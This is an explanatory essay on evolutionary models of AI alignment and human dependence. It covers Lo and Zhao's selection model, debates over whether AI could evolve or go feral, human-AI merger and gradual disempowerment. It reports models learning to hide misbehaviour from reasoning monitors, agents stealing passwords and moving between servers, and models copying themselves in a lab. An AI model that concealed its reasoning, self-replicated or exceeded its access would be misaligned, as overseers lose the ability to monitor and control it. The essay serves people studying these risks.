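If people target correctly less than about 74 per cent of the time, no alignment survives, even when AI depends on them completely. Nor does any survive once AI's own capacity to recover reaches about 53 per cent of people's, however accurate people are. If disasters are rarer, people have to be more accurate and AI has to be more dependent. With a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the thresholds are about 86 per cent for accuracy and 20 per cent for AI's capacity to recover.

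The results also depend on the instances in a lineage acting independently, so that some help and others don't. If they all act together, the lineage loses the protection of that mixture. With a 5 per cent chance of disaster and perfect targeting, alignment then stops being worthwhile when AI's own capacity reaches only about 16 per cent of people's.

AI could become less dependent on people in two ways. First, a lineage could use some of its resources to repair itself. Selection would favour this as soon as self-repair gave the lineage more protection than using the same resources to help people. At that point, the share of resources best devoted to helping people would drop suddenly to zero. Second, AI could become more numerous. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, each one can expect less help as the population grows, so even a weak ability to recover alone matters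 more.

People might also stop targeting their help. Checking which systems deserve it takes time and money, but everybody benefits from better AI behaviour, so each person would rather leave the checking to others. Lo and Zhao treat careful checking as an inherited human trait. If all the benefits are shared, people who check have fewer descendants than those who don't, and checking eventually dies out. If those who check get some extra benefit, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it.

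A company that pays for careful checks has higher costs than a competitor that relies on those checks without paying for them. This problem can arise in a market within a year, so regulators may have to make both companies pay. Natural selection could create the same problem among people, but far too slowly to matter soon, as the gradual spread of lactase persistence suggests.

The assumption that people help only after disasters is probably too pessimistic for AI today, because customers routinely reward useful systems. In Lo and Zhao's model, if these everyday rewards favour aligned instances by enough to offset the disadvantage of helping, selection favours complete alignment even if no disasters occur. But customers pay for what benefits them, which can harm other people.

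### Why some alignment may not be enough

Even if selection favours some alignment, people may not survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned instances raise human population growth, that self-directed ones lower it, and that both effects become stronger as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If there is no limit to AI's influence, the aligned share has to exceed

harm/(harm + benefit)

where harm is the effect of a self-directed instance and benefit is the effect of an aligned one. If the two are equal, more than half of AI must be aligned. With 90 per cent accuracy and self-restoration at 20 per cent of people's capacity, selection favours only 14 per cent, so the human population would eventually shrink to nothing.

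This requires AI that can outgrow people without their help. If AI can't restore itself at all, Butler is partly right, because AI's dependence on people keeps them from dying out. When the human population shrinks, people repair less AI, disasters then reduce the amount of AI, and the population can recover. People may still go through terrible declines.

Chance matters more when AI can restore itself. A growing human population can offer AI more help, which favours alignment, and aligned AI in turn helps people, while a shrinking population has the opposite effect. In 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point but different sequences of disasters, AI became aligned enough within ten human generations to secure continued human population growth.

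Bad behaviour can be punished instead of good behaviour being rewarded, but harsher punishment isn't always better. In one example, inspectors misjudge 10 per cent of instances and restrict copying by those they judge self-directed. With mild penalties, self-directed AI keeps its advantage. If the penalty cuts an instance's copying by more than about 56 per cent, spending resources on looking aligned becomes worthwhile, because honest systems are still penalised by mistake. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) as evidence that this can happen. When developers strongly penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it.

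Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They don't know how likely the disasters are, how accurate people would be or how much AI would affect population growth. When they tried 400,000 combinations of illustrative values, only 2.4 per cent produced enough alignment for human survival, but more favourable ranges raised this to 99.7 per cent. They mostly assume that AI adapts immediately to whatever selection favours, and their model leaves out enhanced people, companies, governments and any AI that plans ahead. They used ChatGPT and Claude to help derive and check the results, which makes independent checking more important.

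### Whether AI is evolving at all

The model matters only if AI lineages compete to reproduce. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that natural selection among AI systems could begin soon. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people choose which systems get copied, from ecosystem scenarios, in which systems spread in open environments without human control. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports that all three want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. AI could evolve much faster than animals because it can pass on acquired improvements and design new ones.

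The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks they exaggerate how close this is. In *The Selfish Machine*, he and Simon Friederich compared today's AI to domesticated animals and argued that competition between AI products needn't make them selfish. Dog breeders have mostly selected for tameness, and AI developers likewise select for systems that do what customers want. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI could be very dangerous if it went feral, meaning it reproduced without supervision.

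*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay precautions against serious or irreversible harm. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objected that excessive caution about nuclear power has itself led to deaths, because countries burned fossil fuels instead. He also argued that current AI has no drives of its own and does nothing until given a task. A reader replied that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had stolen passwords and moved between servers without human help. The attack shows that an AI can do a lot of damage while pursuing a task people set, but not that the agents were competing to reproduce.

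Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. In a 2024 laboratory experiment, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University gave two openly available models the tools to copy themselves on a computer. One model succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent. To evolve outside the laboratory, the copies would also have to find and keep their own computing power. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest that regulators should test both the model itself and whether the software surrounding it lets it copy itself, pass on changes and compete.

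For now, AI development is closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild, to use Boudry's comparison. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) argues that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. AI's breeders are rival companies, which select partly for what sells. Dog breeders had complete control over reproduction and still produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe, because buyers liked flat faces.

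### Becoming one organism

Mutual benefit would be more secure if neither side could reproduce without the other. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether people and AI could become dependent on each other in this way. They mainly compare this to the complex cell, which began when one microbe came to live inside another. The inner microbe's descendants are mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy. Mitochondria mostly do well only if the cell does, so selection favours those that help it.

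Licklider's fig tree and wasp need each other, but they remain separate species with separate offspring. For people and AI to go beyond mutual dependence, each pair would have to reproduce as a unit. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes how this might happen. A child would receive a device with a copy of the algorithms from its parents' devices. Families with a better combination of genes and algorithms would have more surviving children, who would inherit both.

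In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) distinguishes this from two other possibilities. In one, a central AI that never reproduces changes the conditions in which people evolve. In the other, AI lineages that reproduce independently form partnerships with people. Current language models are closest to the central AI. Millions of users share the same model, and its developer replaces it for all of them at once. Children therefore don't inherit their parents' version, and selection can't favour one family's combination of people and AI over another's.

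A merger might not be good for the people in it, either. Mitochondria have lost most of their original genes and can't live outside a cell. According to a release from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, Rainey's institute accepts that many such transitions involved a loss of autonomy, and says that governments and other institutions will affect what happens to people more than technology will.

AI could change human evolution even if people never merge with machines. In a 2024 article in The Quarterly Review of Biology, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks considered how AI might affect who has children, for example through dating apps and artificial companions. He also speculated that relying on computers might continue a trend towards smaller human brains. Such effects are plausible but would probably take many generations. In *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026), Brooks doesn't regard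 current trends as evidence that a major evolutionary transition has begun.

### Losing influence gradually

People could lose control of their future without any AI evolving or rebelling. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work and fight the wars, these institutions will have less reason to care what people want. Some states funded by oil revenue already give their citizens little say, since they don't rely on taxing them.

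Kulveit and colleagues think the losses could reinforce each other. A company that relies on AI could use its wealth to lobby for laws that suit it, and AI-made media could make those laws seem normal. Each step might look sensible to the people taking it. Making each AI obey its user wouldn't solve the problem, because competing users would still have to hand over decisions or fall behind.

Sceptics can answer that obedient AI would be the best possible protection. People could ask it to warn them if they were losing influence and to help them organise to resist the loss. They could also own shares in the automated economy and keep their votes. Democracies generally look after pensioners, who do no paid work. But pensioners have working relatives, and governments still need the cooperation of most adults. Nobody knows whether votes and property rights would survive for long if the people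 who held them had nothing else to bargain with.

Lo and Zhao offer a simple model of part of this process, in which people either keep the ability to manage without AI, which puts them at a disadvantage, or rely on it and suffer when it fails. The share of people that selection keeps independent equals the chance of a serious failure in each human generation divided by the size of that disadvantage. If the chance is 10 per cent and the disadvantage is 30 per cent, a third of people stay independent. In one of their examples, control over AI requires 40 per cent of people to be independent. More reliable AI would fail less often, so fewer people would stay independent and people would be less able to control it. This is another reason to take the loss of unaided skill seriously, even when the assistant performs well.

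### Whether abler people would keep AI dependent

Lo and Zhao's model could represent enhanced people as judging AI more accurately and being better at restoring it. Lo and Zhao don't discuss this, so what follows is an inference from their equations.

In the earlier example, there is a 5 per cent chance of disaster and a 10 per cent loss from helping. If people target correctly 90 per cent of the time, alignment disappears when AI's capacity to recover on its own reaches 32 per cent of people's capacity to restore it. Perfect accuracy raises that limit to 53 per cent. If AI's capacity doubled every year, perfect accuracy would preserve alignment for about nine months longer. Doubling people's capacity to restore AI would add exactly one more year.

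A single improvement in human ability would only delay the end of AI's dependence on people. To preserve that dependence, people would have to improve as fast as AI for as long as AI kept improving, but genetic enhancement takes about 25 years to produce each new group of researchers. Enhanced designers might even shorten the delay by building systems that recover from faults on their own, because such systems are more useful.

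People could instead keep AI dependent on them, for example by refusing to let it run chip factories, power stations and data centres without human involvement. More capable people might be better at designing such rules and spotting attempts to get round them. But the rules would work only if rival companies and countries also followed them, which would mean giving up the profits of full automation.

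Kindness can have reasons other than dependence. The United States now has more than six million horses, about twice as many as in 1960, and people keep many of them because they enjoy their company. An AI that cared about people for their own sake could likewise treat them well after it stopped needing them. Lo and Zhao leave such motives out of their model, but alignment in the usual sense is largely an attempt to create them.
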